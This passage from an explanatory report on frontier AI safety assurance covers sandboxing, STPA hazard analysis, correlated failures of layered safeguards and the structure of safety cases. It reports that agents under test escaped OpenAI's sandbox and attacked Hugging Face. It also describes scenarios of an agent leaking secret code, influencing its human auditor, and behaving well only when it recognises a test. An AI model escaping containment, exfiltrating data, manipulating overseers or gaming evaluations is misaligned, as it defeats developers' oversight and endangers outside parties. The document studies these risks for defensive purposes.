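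OpenAI treats isolation as its own responsibility. Its Frontier Governance Framework lists sandboxing among the company's security measures, with outgoing network traffic restricted "by default". The framework names the legal entities responsible for compliance, OpenAI OpCo LLC in the United States and OpenAI Ireland Limited in the EU, but it names no person or team responsible for the sandbox. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* listed the security of its research environments among the safeguards the company was strengthening.

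It is harder to say which provisions applied, because a model under test falls between the categories in both documents.

| Provision | Does it apply to a model under test? |
|---|---|
| Governance framework: assessment of systemic risks | Only "in some cases", if the risk comes from getting around oversight |
| Governance framework: sandboxing | Yes, though OpenAI lists it as a measure against insider threats |
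| Preparedness Framework, High cyber level: safeguards against a misaligned model | Only in large-scale internal deployment |
| Preparedness Framework, High level: security controls | Yes, during development |
| Preparedness Framework, Critical level: further safeguards | Yes, once a model reaches that level or OpenAI forecasts that it will |

Both documents had named the hazard. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that models able to bypass its sandboxing or monitoring could compromise its ability to track and mitigate every other risk. The newer framework's definition of loss of control includes evading a developer's controls. A control also existed, but OpenAI lacked good evidence that it would work against these models.

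That evidence is hard to get without circular reasoning. A sandbox holds only if the model inside can't find and exploit a flaw in it, and developers run hacking tests to measure that same ability. Their confidence that the test is safe therefore rests on an assumption about the model's limits that the test has yet to confirm. Testing a version that rarely refuses, as the Preparedness Framework recommends, makes the result more informative but removes one of the model's own protections, so more depends on the sandbox.

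Whatever allowed the July escape, the written guarantee was also weaker than the assumption it had to support. Its traffic restrictions applied "by default", which leaves room for exceptions, but a test that could end in an attack on a real company needs a guarantee that no route to that company exists.

A guarantee that "nothing in this environment can reach the live internet" would have been easy to write, because it is precise and requires nothing of the model's character. The difficulty was making it true and knowing whether it was true, so the incident doesn't confirm that nobody can write contracts for AI.

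California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI, alleging that it missed or ignored earlier signs that its agents were escaping the test environment while it assured the public of strict controls and constant oversight, CBS News reports. He counts the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 known incidents. If he is right, OpenAI had evidence before July against its assumption that the test environment was secure, and kept relying on that assumption. OpenAI replies that it has made an extensive and transparent effort to understand and address the problem, and that the suit singles it out. The case relies on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, which apply regardless of how much computing power a model used or whether the company had released it. General laws like these can cover a hazard that two frameworks both leave out, though usually after the harm has happened.

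OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, concludes that the company should not rely on sandboxing alone. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access, and it monitors all internal deployments that use tools. It requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. These reviews address the gap for models under test more directly than either framework does, although OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions but is not required to.

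OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models continuously try to escape their sandboxes and reach the internet. This is the right kind of evidence because it tests directly whether the sandboxes hold, instead of inferring it from the models' supposed limits. But the model in training may be stronger than any available today, so OpenAI will have to repeat the test with each new model before relying on the sandbox to contain it.

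## Interactions and shared failures among controls

OpenAI's continuous escape attempts test a single control, the sandbox. A developer that tested every control that hard would still have to defend the fourth premise in the argument for completeness, that the controls create no new hazards together and do not fail together. In an *interaction hazard*, every part works as specified and the whole still does harm, so making each control more reliable won't fix it. In a *common-cause failure*, several controls miss the same thing for one shared reason. Adding more controls helps only if they don't share that weakness.

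### Safety as a property of the whole system

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents in complex systems, argues that safety is a property of a whole system in its surroundings, so inspecting the parts one at a time can't establish it. *Assurance of System Safety* (Gleirscher and Kugele, 2019) illustrates her view with a mobile robot. All its components work, but it kills someone because its designers never gave it the ability to stop early for moving obstacles, an omission that could be called a design fault.

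At the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator, technicians can safely enter the tunnel and a beam can safely circulate in it, but not at the same time, so an interlock prevents the two from coinciding. Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, concludes more generally that operators have to check whether a combination of conditions is acceptable, even when each condition is within its own limits, and also check the path from one combination to another. AI developers could use interlocks too. Testers may need a model that rarely refuses, and other staff may need open internet access, but software could stop anyone from combining the two.

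Rules from different sources can conflict directly or indirectly. In a direct conflict, one rule might require two people to approve any access to a model's files, while another requires the engineer on duty to remove a compromised model's files within ten minutes. If only one engineer works at night, nobody can obey both rules, and the first night drill will reveal the problem. An indirect conflict is harder to notice because staff can obey both rules even though one defeats the purpose of the other.

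### A privacy rule that defeats an investigation

Leveson's method for finding such problems is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which she and John Thomas set out in a 2018 handbook. Engineers have used it in aviation, railways and defence. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes STPA's four steps, which can also be applied to a small example.

Suppose the invented company whose assistant reads customers' email and pays their invoices has a privacy rule that deletes the assistant's logs after 30 days. Its incident rule requires staff to investigate any wrong payment within 15 days of a complaint, using the records available.

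The analysis starts with losses, meaning outcomes the people concerned want to avoid, and the hazards that lead to them. Here the loss is that customers lose money, and the hazard is that the assistant keeps paying invoices after an unexplained wrong payment. Inverting the hazard gives a constraint on the system: the assistant must not keep paying invoices while the cause of a wrong payment is unknown.

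Next, the analysts draw the control structure, a map of who gives orders to whom and what information comes back. A privacy officer sets the deletion period, and the log system deletes the logs. An incident team can correct the assistant or suspend its payments. The team learns from complaints that something went wrong and uses the logs to find out why. The map shows that the incident team needs records the privacy officer controls, a dependence that appears in neither rule.

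In the third step, the analysts look for unsafe control actions by asking four standard questions about each order on the map. The table applies these questions to the order to delete logs.

| How the order could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | Logs pile up, and a thief steals years of email |
| Giving it causes harm | The system deletes logs for an account under investigation |
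| It comes at the wrong time | The system deletes the logs on day 30, and the complaint arrives on day 45 |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | A clean-up of old logs runs on into recent ones |

The last step is to write loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe action could happen. The privacy officer chose to have logs deleted after 30 days on the assumption that customers notice a wrong payment within a week or two. But a customer whose payment went to a fraudster thinks the invoice is settled, and finds out only when the real supplier asks for the money six weeks later. The incident team opens an investigation, finds no logs, records the cause as unknown and closes the case on time. The assistant keeps paying the fraudster. Nobody tells the privacy officer, so the deletion period stays at 30 days.

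The company has obeyed both the privacy rule and the incident rule. A crosswalk would probably match each rule to a different set of provisions, and both rows would look complete.

Freezing the logs when a complaint arrives would not work here, because the complaint comes 15 days too late. The company could instead keep a short record of each payment and the instruction behind it for six months, and delete everything else after 30 days. It would then need to repeat the analysis, because a thief could steal that record too. It could also enforce the constraint directly by suspending payments for any customer whose case ends with the cause unknown.

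### A trial of STPA on frontier AI

Mylius tried the method on a scenario from a published sketch of a safety case. In the scenario, an AI company doesn't fully trust the agent it uses for research on secret code, and the agent might try to send the code outside the company. The controls include AI monitors, a human auditor, automated code review and a team that can shut down the whole deployment. Mylius focused on one hazard, the leak of sensitive data, and wrote loss scenarios for four unsafe control actions.

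Some of the causes he found have little to do with how clever the agent is. In one scenario, the team detects a leak but delays the shutdown because the company wants the research finished and the security staff lack the authority to insist. In another, a command to clear the agent's memory fails, and the system has no check to detect the failure. In a third, the agent influences the human auditor's judgement, which the designers had assumed would stay independent. Benchmarking the agent or the monitors would not reveal any of these problems.

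Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that unstructured methods, such as workshops and expert discussions, may miss. The evidence supports only this tentative claim, because he didn't ask a second team to analyse the same system in a workshop, and the safety case he started from was a sketch not meant to be exhaustive. He also worked from a published scenario instead of a real company's system, and accepts that other systematic methods might find the same causes.

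The trial is weaker still as a test of whether STPA completes a hazard list. Mylius took 18 hazards from an assumed threat model and explored how one of them could arise. A full analysis derives hazards from losses, so it could add hazards to the list, but it can't find one that leads only to a loss nobody named. All six losses in his example, such as lost productivity or a damaged reputation, fall on the AI company. He notes that a full analysis might include losses to others, such as a threat to national security. A developer that left those out could follow every step of STPA correctly and never consider harm to the public.

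STPA takes time, but perhaps less than its reputation suggests. In a Google pilot on the reliability of its services, two engineers worked part-time for five months. Google says that fixing the defects they found would likely have prevented at least four major incidents. Mylius recommends that AI companies without a structured method start with a similar trial on one threat.

### Models that are harmless one at a time

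Mylius drew his system's boundary around one company, but some interactions cross that boundary. Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* that several models might together exceed a company's threshold for catastrophic risk even if each is below it.

Suppose a harmful project needs two rare skills, and one company's model has the first while another company's model has the second. Each company finds that its own model can't complete the project and truthfully reports that the model is below the threshold. Someone with access to both models could still complete the project. Kasirzadeh also describes a slower version of this problem with no attacker, in which automation spreads across many fields until the combined effect is dangerous, although no single system is.

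This criticism was aimed at the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, which defined a catastrophe as devastation directly caused by "an AI model". Anthropic has revised the policy many times since, so the wording is out of date. But the gap in testing remains wherever companies still judge one model at a time against a threshold. Combining their frameworks doesn't close the gap, because a developer that adopts a competitor's threshold still applies it to its own model.

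Kasirzadeh suggests simulating how models interact, but warns against relying on simulators alone because their results may not hold in the real world. As an easier first step, a developer could let its testers also use widely available models, so that a test measures what its own model adds to them.

### The case for many layers

Developers usually respond to the weakness of any single control by adding others. This approach, called *defence in depth*, uses several protections that can each prevent the harm alone, so harm occurs only if all of them fail.

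The argument for combining safeguards is strong, and Dung and Mai (2025) quantify it in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. Preventing a catastrophe takes extremely high reliability, and no known AI safety technique comes close. A technique that fails once in 100 times would be impressive but still not good enough. But if ten techniques each fail once in ten times, and their failures are independent, all ten fail together only once in ten billion times. Ten mediocre safeguards would then be far better than one very good one, and nobody would have to solve the whole problem. Nuclear plants rely on the same principle, with emergency measures ready in case normal operation fails.

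A smaller example shows how much depends on independence. Suppose a developer has a filter on requests, a model trained to refuse harmful ones, and a monitor that checks the answers, and that each misses 10% of harmful requests. If the misses are independent, the joint miss rate is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 = 0.1%

Out of 10,000 harmful requests, about 10 get through.

Now suppose that 5% of harmful requests escape all three safeguards for one reason. Perhaps the developer trained all three on the same examples, which left out one kind of harm. Each safeguard still misses 10% overall, so it misses all of that 5% and some fraction q of the other 95%:

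0.10 = 0.05 + 0.95q, so q = 0.05 / 0.95 ≈ 0.0526

If those other misses are independent, then:

joint miss rate = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526³ ≈ 0.05 + 0.00014 ≈ 5%

About 501 requests in 10,000 now get through, 50 times as many as before. Testing each safeguard separately would not reveal this increase, because each one misses 10% in both cases.

For n safeguards that each miss a share p of cases, with a share c escaping all of them for one reason, the joint miss rate J is:

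J = c + (1 − c) × ((p − c) / (1 − c))ⁿ

The table gives the results when each safeguard misses 10%.

| Share that escapes every safeguard for one reason | Joint miss rate, 3 safeguards | Joint miss rate, 10 safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 0.00000001% |
| 1% | 1.07% | 1.00% |
| 5% | 5.01% | 5.00% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |

With a shared weakness of 5%, adding seven safeguards prevents almost none of the joint misses. Reducing the shared weakness to 1% would prevent nearly four-fifths of them without adding safeguards.

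### Why safeguards miss the same cases

Safeguards can fail together even if they have no parts, data or designers in common, because some cases are hard for everyone. Two researchers, Eckhardt and Lee, worked this out for software decades ago, and Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies their model to pairs of AI systems, such as one that writes code and another that checks it. The same mathematics works for two safeguards. Let a(x) and b(x) be their chances of missing a case x, and suppose that on any given case the two misses are independent. Across all cases:

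P(both miss) = E[a] × E[b] + Cov(a, b)

The first term is the product of the average miss rates. The second, the covariance, is positive when the same cases tend to be difficult for both safeguards. If half of all cases are easy and half are hard, and each safeguard misses 2% of the easy ones and 18% of the hard ones, each misses 10% on average. Multiplying the averages gives a joint miss rate of 1%, but the true rate is (0.02² + 0.18²) / 2, or 1.64%.

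AI developers add other sources of dependence to this. One is the borrowing between frameworks, which leads them to omit the same hazards.

Shared test sets can also cause controls to share failures. A developer might tune its filter, model and monitor until all three do well on one benchmark. They will probably improve on the kinds of request the benchmark contains, and perhaps not on any others. Retesting them on the same benchmark won't reveal whether they still fail on other kinds.

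A shared evaluator can put the same error into several reports. If one AI model grades the answers in three different tests and mistakes a certain kind of harmful answer for a safe one, all three results will be too favourable. Hiring separate firms helps only if they don't use the same grader. Ghanem points out that IEEE 1012, a long-established engineering standard for independent verification, requires technical, managerial and financial independence. Two organisations could meet all three requirements and still license the same AI model or train their own models on the same public data. Ghanem also makes a wider claim that AI systems which build, defend and attack software will all share blind spots, but nobody has yet tested this hypothesis across all three roles.

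### Models that recognise tests

A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could undermine all the evidence from testing at once. A model might learn to do this without any plan to deceive, because careful behaviour earns rewards in situations that look like tests.

Suppose a model does something harmful in 10% of real tasks. It recognises 90% of test tasks as tests and behaves perfectly in those. In the rest, it behaves as it would in real use, so a test would find harm in 10% of the remaining 10%, or 1% of all test tasks. Three evaluators with different staff and tasks would each report about 1%. Their agreement would look like strong confirmation, even though the true rate is ten times higher. Taking the worst of the three results is a sensible precaution against many other errors, but here it would still give about 1%.

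Training may have a related weakness. Dung and Mai checked seven AI safety techniques against seven conditions that could make them fail. They judged that six of the techniques could fail if a model generalises dangerously from its safety training, for example by behaving well in situations like those in training and badly elsewhere. The three techniques that are easiest to adopt share almost all their failure conditions. One of the three is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it is based on their own reasoning, not experiments. It also doesn't estimate how likely each condition is, so two techniques with the same failure conditions could differ greatly in risk.

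A developer can reduce its dependence on tests by using controls that don't rely on the model behaving well. A server with no route to the internet stays disconnected whether or not the model detects that it is being tested. Monitoring real use also helps, because it shows the behaviour that the tests were meant to predict. But monitoring may detect harm only after it has happened, and a model that recognises tests might also recognise when it is being monitored.

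### Measurements of layered AI safeguards

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested whether safeguards for AI agents miss the same dangerous actions. These safeguards decide whether to allow an action that an agent proposes, such as deleting a database. Yang used a set of 174 fixed rules, which look for patterns in the text of the action, and four AI models acting as judges. Of the 1,119 labelled actions in the test set, 560 were dangerous enough to block.

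| Pair of safeguards | Missed by each alone | Joint rate if independent | Actual joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |
| Fixed rules and an AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |

The two AI judges together did little better than one, much as in the example with a 5% shared weakness. The number of actions that both the rules and the judge missed was about what would be expected if their misses were independent. Yang does not claim that they are independent, because seven joint misses are too few to rule out substantial dependence.

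The rules' results also call for caution because their developers had already tuned or corrected the rules using two of the study's three collections of actions. On the third, the rules missed 53% of the dangerous actions. The study also didn't test an attacker who adapted to the safeguards. Such an attacker would look for actions that get past all of them, so a low joint miss rate on a fixed set of actions is weak evidence that the safeguards would stop a determined attacker.

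A safeguard's performance on its own was a poor guide to how much it added to other safeguards. Extra rules for cloud computing reduced the rule set's own miss rate by 20%, but caught nothing that a panel of three judges had missed. Yang also compared adding the rule set to a three-judge panel with adding a fourth judge, counting a referral to a human as a miss. Across the four possible three-judge panels, the rule set caught a total of 86 actions that the panels had missed, while the fourth judge caught 22.

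In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) placed seven safeguards around two older open-weight models, which anyone can download, and tested them against attackers, including some who adapted to the defences. They found that the safeguards did not fail independently. They couldn't determine whether this was because the safeguards work in similar ways or because some harmful requests are harder to stop.

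Wherever the data were precise enough to tell, the assembled system also let through more attacks than forecast from separate tests of its parts. It wrongly refused 83% of a set of harmless requests, compared with a forecast of 60%. These rates come from old models and particular attacks, so they are weak evidence about current products. But multiplying the separate test results made this system look both safer and more useful than it was, and the same calculation could mislead other developers.

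More evidence comes from panels of AI judges, which developers use to grade other models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

By the same formula, a panel of any size with that correlation is equivalent to at most 1/0.21, or about 4.8, independent judges. Ignoring the judges' shared errors can change a study's conclusion. In up to 28% of comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only if the researchers ignored these errors.

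Using judges from different companies doesn't solve the problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to about two independent votes. The judges in that study assessed how sentences relate in meaning, which people often disagree about, so the figure may differ for clear safety violations. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), errors are more strongly correlated between models that share a developer or base architecture, and between more accurate models. Hossain and colleagues likewise found stronger dependence among the most accurate judges, including those from different providers. A developer that picks the best available model from each of three companies may therefore get less variety than it expects.

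### What diverse layers still add

Extra safeguards can still help when they share weaknesses. In the example with a 5% shared weakness, three safeguards let through half as many harmful requests as one. As Alotaibi and Ahmed point out, a second safeguard helps whenever it blocks something the first lets through, and correlation reduces this benefit without removing it.

Software engineers have studied shared failures since 1986, when Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers write separate versions of a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems that write code. They ran 48 working versions on a million inputs. At least two versions failed on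 429 of those inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

Ron and colleagues then let the versions vote in groups of three. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group. This supports using several versions, but the averages overstate the benefit because one very bad version had 10,469 failures, more than half the total. Without it, the single-version average would be about 173. The worst group still failed on 419 inputs, probably because many versions had made the same mistake in a geometric calculation. Voting removed errors peculiar to one version, but not those that most of a group shared. The experiment tested ordinary software, so it supports the principle of diversity more than any particular set of AI safeguards.

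A safeguard is best combined with one that does well where it does badly. In the earlier example, both safeguards missed 2% of easy cases and 18% of hard ones. Suppose a different kind of safeguard misses 18% of the cases that are easy for the first and 2% of those that are hard for it. Each still misses 10% on average, but together they miss only 0.02 × 0.18, or 0.36%, which is better than the 1% expected if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Miller, who extended Eckhardt and Lee's work, showed that deliberately using different methods can in principle do better than independence. Yang's combination of fixed rules and AI judges is a practical attempt at this.

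Adding controls also creates more possible conflicts. Three controls form 3 pairs and ten form 45, and any pair might have a problem like the one with the deleted logs. A developer has reason to prefer a few controls that fail in different ways to a larger set with the same weaknesses.

The developer can tell which kind it has by running all its safeguards on the same cases and recording which cases each one misses. For a pair of safeguards, Ghanem proposes dividing the actual joint failure rate by the rate expected if they failed independently. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a higher ratio means the two tend to fail together. For Yang's results, the ratio is about 4.7 for the two AI judges and 0.9 for the rules and a judge.

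Good safeguards should rarely all miss the same harmful case, so measuring how often they do takes a large test. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, a developer would need to test about 3,000 harmful cases and find none that every safeguard missed.

The test cases must also include whatever the safeguards all miss. In the example with a 5% shared weakness, suppose the developer took its test cases from the same source as its training examples, so the neglected kind of harm appears in neither. Each safeguard would then seem to miss 5.3% of cases, and their misses would look independent. The measured joint miss rate would be about 0.015%, or one case in 7,000, but in real use one harmful request in 20 would get through. A developer can guard against this by getting some of its test cases from people who didn't help build or train the safeguards and haven't seen the training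 examples.

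## How a safety case argues that no hazard has been left out

A developer that has run all its safeguards on the same cases still needs a safety case, which explains why the results show that the whole system is safe enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) puts the burden of proof on the developer, so a system counts as unsafe until someone makes a convincing argument that it isn't. Besides showing that it followed its own safety framework, the developer has to justify the framework by explaining why a model below every threshold in it would be safe enough to release.

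### Claims, arguments, evidence and context

A *claim* is a statement that is either true or false, such as "this model can't help an amateur grow a dangerous pathogen". *Evidence* is a test result, audit report or other record that is relevant to the claim. The *argument* is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, and the *context* is the system and conditions of use for which the argument holds.

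Suppose a developer asks 50 amateurs to attempt a harmless version of the lab work, and those with access to the model do no better than those with only a search engine. These results are evidence. The argument is that the amateurs resemble the people who might misuse the model, and that the harmless task is no harder than the dangerous one. The context includes the model's version and tools. If the developer later connects the model to software that designs DNA, the results, though still accurate, will no longer support the claim.

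Nobody can directly test the claim that a system is safe, so developers split it into smaller claims, often one for each hazard. In a safety case sketched by Buhl and colleagues, the top claim is that the system has less than a one in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. They split this into claims that the model lacks particular dangerous abilities.

### What makes the split valid

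Suppose a developer proves that it has pathogen misuse, cyberattacks and the theft of its model under control. The system could still cause a disaster in a way that nobody listed, so this doesn't prove that the system is safe. To show that, the developer also has to claim that the list contains every hazard that matters, which is called a *completeness claim*.

Even a complete list of hazards isn't enough if they can combine. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* points out that Google DeepMind's framework assesses misuse, misalignment and automated AI research, but not risks that combine them. For example, a model with goals of its own might quietly give a malicious user more help than they asked for. A test of malicious users with an obedient model could miss this, and so could a test of a misaligned model with ordinary users. The developer therefore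 also has to claim that combined hazards won't cause harm that the separate claims don't cover.

A simple inequality shows how the claims fit together. Let pᵢ be the chance that listed hazard i causes severe harm, u the chance that an unlisted hazard does, and c the chance that listed hazards do so only in combination. Then:

P(severe harm) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ + u + c

Suppose the developer will accept a total risk of 1% and shows that each of six hazards has at most a 0.15% chance of causing severe harm. The six add up to at most 0.9%, so the top claim, that total risk is at most 1%, follows only if the risk from unlisted hazards (u) and the risk from combinations of hazards (c) add up to no more than 0.1%. A developer implicitly assumes that u is zero if it doesn't claim that its list of hazards is complete, and that c is zero if it ignores combinations.

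The inequality also shows why developers can't judge each hazard separately against the overall limit. Six hazards at 0.5% each would all fall below a 1% limit, but together they could reach 3%.

### Methods for building the argument

*Assurance 2.0* (2020) describes a method of the same name that makes missing premises easier to notice. Adelard founder Robin Bloomfield and computer scientist John Rushby developed it. A safety case that follows the method uses five standard kinds of step, such as splitting a claim or supporting it with evidence. Each step has a *side-claim* that explains why the step is justified. When a step splits a claim into hazards, the side-claim has to include that the list of hazards is complete.

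The method also requires a systematic search for *defeaters*, which are specific reasons to doubt part of the case. Suppose a developer cites an audit to show that only authorised staff can reach its model's weights. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a report that an outsider copied the weights last month. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the quality of the evidence, for instance that the auditor checked too few accounts. An undercutting defeater is a reason why the evidence, even if sound, doesn't support the claim, for instance that the audited servers don't hold the weights.

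A claim challenged by a defeater counts as unsupported, as does every claim that depends on it, until the developer refutes the defeater, changes the system or accepts what remains as a minor *residual doubt*. A single unresolved doubt about whether the list of hazards is complete therefore leaves the claim "the system is safe" unsupported, however good the evidence about each listed hazard.

Other methods connect the argument to the work of finding hazards. *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases* (Gleirscher and Carlan, 2017) presents a reusable pattern with three modules. The first is for arguing that engineers have dealt with each category of hazard, the second for tracing how each hazard arises, and the third for showing that engineers specified, built and checked a countermeasure.

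They applied it to the controller for a train's doors. One way to find hazards is to start from a harmful event, such as a train leaving with its doors open, and work back to its causes. This showed that the main door sensor and its backups could fail together, so the system needed more robust sensors. Another way is to start from a faulty part and work forward to its effects. For example, the controller could calculate the wrong door position, so it needs a check that detects inconsistent data. Working in both directions gives the completeness claim some support, because analysts may find a hazard in one direction that they missed in the other.

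In a trial with 18 students, four of the six groups could use the pattern directly. But Gleirscher and Carlan set aside common-cause failures and left for later work how to argue that the hazard analysis itself is trustworthy. Engineers can use the pattern to show that they dealt with every hazard they identified, but not that their list of hazards is complete.

McGeorge and Glomsrud draw their modular arguments in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard diagram style that puts claims in rectangles, strategies in parallelograms and justifications in ovals. They require a justification for every strategy, because without one nobody can tell whether the conclusion follows. If a diagram split an argument by hazard, an empty oval would make it easy to see that nobody had claimed the list of hazards was complete. They use a separate method to show that the contracts are complete, including how components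 interact.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* offers templates for claims, arguments and evidence, and patterns for four recurring problems. One pattern is for systems with no agreed right answer to test against. For example, a government that wants AI to help assess tenders might argue that the system is no riskier than the existing process. Another pattern is for models that change after release. Developers can use a template as a reminder to write a completeness claim, but they still have to find the support for it.

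That support could come from a theory, in the Assurance 2.0 sense of the word. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes theories as reusable templates that an author can fill in for a particular case. If engineers agreed on a good method of searching for hazards in AI systems, a developer could cite it as a theory. The developer would then have to argue only that the method suits its system and that its analysts applied the method properly.

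### Two trials of Assurance 2.0

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to a published template for arguing that an AI model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The template splits this into two claims, that the model wouldn't help anyone carry out conventional attacks and that it poses no risk of novel ones. If "novel" means "not conventional", the two claims cover every attack by definition. But the second claim is then hard to establish, because nobody can test a model for kinds of attack that nobody has thought of.

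The template therefore relies on monitoring after release. In a version with invented details, the developer detects any novel attack within a day, updates its safety case within five more days and takes the model offline within one more day. The total is seven days only if no time passes between the steps, so Barrett and colleagues list this assumption as a side-claim. The rest of the argument is that no past novel attack caused more than $1 billion in losses in the seven days after its detection, so an AI-enabled one won't either.

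The safety case does not account for the fact that attackers sometimes exploit a flaw for a long time before anyone notices, or that a company under commercial pressure might not follow its own shutdown procedure. It also considers only financial losses, so its claims about money could all be true even if an attack killed hospital patients.

Fifty copies of a small OpenAI model were prompted to play different experts and estimate how likely each of eight doubts about the template was to prove correct. The average estimates were between 62% and 73% for seven of the doubts, and 19% for the doubt that a model might scheme to get around fine-tuning. These figures are weak evidence, because copies of one model are likely to share many of its errors.

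Barrett and colleagues also calculated how much confidence the parts of the argument have to provide. The seven-day claim depends on seven items of evidence and side-claims. If they are independent and equally likely to hold, 95% confidence in the whole requires:

p⁷ = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.993

Each item therefore needs about 99.3% confidence, and this is only one small part of a full safety case. Nobody could reasonably be that confident about how executives will behave in a crisis.

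The calculation also gives a more thorough argument a lower total. If the developer adds a completeness claim and is 90% confident in it, the total falls from 95% to about 86%. A developer that left out the claim would report the higher figure for an equally dangerous system. Bloomfield and Rushby advise using such numbers mainly to compare versions of an argument. In separate interviews with 19 safety practitioners, 13 had a negative view of quantifying confidence.

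The second trial addressed completeness more directly. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) wrote a safety case for RobotCorp, an invented company that wants an AI agent to write the software for robots that work beside people. They listed 18 defeaters, and two of the most serious were objections to claims that any split into hazards depends on.

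One defeater was a doubt that the team had identified all residual risks, because employees who work with the agent for months may change their behaviour in ways nobody can foresee. The team concluded that more evidence couldn't settle this doubt. The other was a doubt that four properties were jointly sufficient, which they wouldn't be if they shared a failure mode. Both defeaters remained open. By then the team had changed the decision the case was meant to support, from deploying the agent to investing in better controls for it.

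### A worked fragment for the six hazards

The invented developer with three sources and six hazards can use the same structure. Its top claim might be: "Over the next six months, this version of the model has less than a 1% chance of causing severe harm through the public product, customers' agents or use inside the company." The claim follows if three things are true:

- Each of the six hazards has at most a 0.15% chance of causing severe harm.
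- Hazards missing from the list have less than a 0.05% chance of doing so (the completeness claim).
- The listed hazards and their controls have less than a 0.05% chance of causing severe harm only in combination.

The percentages are placeholders, and a real developer would struggle to defend figures this precise. But to set them, the developer has to decide how much risk each claim is allowed to leave.

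The contracts for the three sources become modules of the case, each supporting claims about particular hazards.

| Module | Assumption | What it supports | Relevant hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The developer has released the model to outside customers | The required controls are in place | Pathogen help, theft of weights, mass manipulation |
| Refusal benchmark | Each harmful request arrives in one message | The model refuses it | Pathogen help, harmful advice |
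| Security certificate | The weights are on production servers | Only authorised accounts can reach them | Theft of weights |

No module supports the claims about the internal research agent or about harmful dealings between two firms' agents. The developer then looks for defeaters and responds to each. Like the company, the tests and changes in the next table are hypothetical.

| Doubt | What it attacks | Response | Status |
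|---|---|---|---|
| Users can spread a harmful request over several messages | Claims on pathogen help and harmful advice | Test 20-message conversations and cap the product at that length | Answered |
| Research servers also hold copies of the weights | Claim on theft | Have the auditor examine those servers too | Answered |
| No control limits the internal research agent | Claim on the research agent | Switch the agent off until it has tested controls | Answered by changing the system |
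| No control covers deals between agents | Claim on agents' dealings | Require human approval for every deal, and test that agents can't avoid it | Answered by changing the system |
| Nobody has tested the monitoring for manipulation | Claim on mass manipulation | Run a mock influence campaign | Open |
| Security staff delete logs after 30 days, but the monitoring needs three months | Claim about combinations | Keep a short record of each account's activity for three months | Answered |
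| The filter and monitoring use the same underlying model | Claim about combinations | Replace one model and run both controls on the same cases, which leaves a few shared misses | Residual doubt |
| All three sources may omit the same hazard | Completeness claim | Ask a separate team to search without seeing the sources | Residual doubt |

One doubt is still unresolved, so the top claim is unsupported, and the developer should run the mock campaign before releasing the model. A developer that only counted filled cells might have released it already.

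Answering one doubt can raise another. For example, a user who reaches the 20-message limit can start a new conversation, so the developer has to test whether the filter detects that it continues the old one.

The doubt about completeness is the hardest to accept responsibly. The separate team may have found only the problem of agents' dealings, which none of the sources mentions. That justifies some confidence, but it doesn't show that the remaining risk is below 0.05%. In their study of the cyber argument, Barrett and colleagues call this a conundrum, because Assurance 2.0 calls for a risk assessment of each residual doubt and nobody can properly assess an unknown hazard. They suggest more emphasis on resilience, which here could mean releasing the model in stages. The developer should also name the executive who accepted the doubt.

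### A procedure for checking the combination

A developer can check its own combination of sources in seven steps:

1. Fix the system boundary, including who will use the model. External reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant only the AI lab or the whole of Google, with about 185,000 employees.
2. Derive hazards independently of the sources. People who haven't read the sources should start from possible harms, including harm to the public, and work back to causes. Mylius found in 2025 that company frameworks mentioned workshops and expert discussions but described no systematic method. Lists from other fields can help. When the RobotCorp team read British guidance on employees who abuse their access, they realised that their case had ignored the possibility of an AI agent manipulating staff.
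3. Map the provisions of each source to the hazards. For each hazard, record which source supplies each of the four parts of coverage, and mark partial matches as partial.
4. Check the assumptions. For each one, find either a guarantee from another part of the system or a fact that someone has verified. If the developer has separate safety cases for its model and its computer infrastructure, it should check that neither assumes something the other contradicts.
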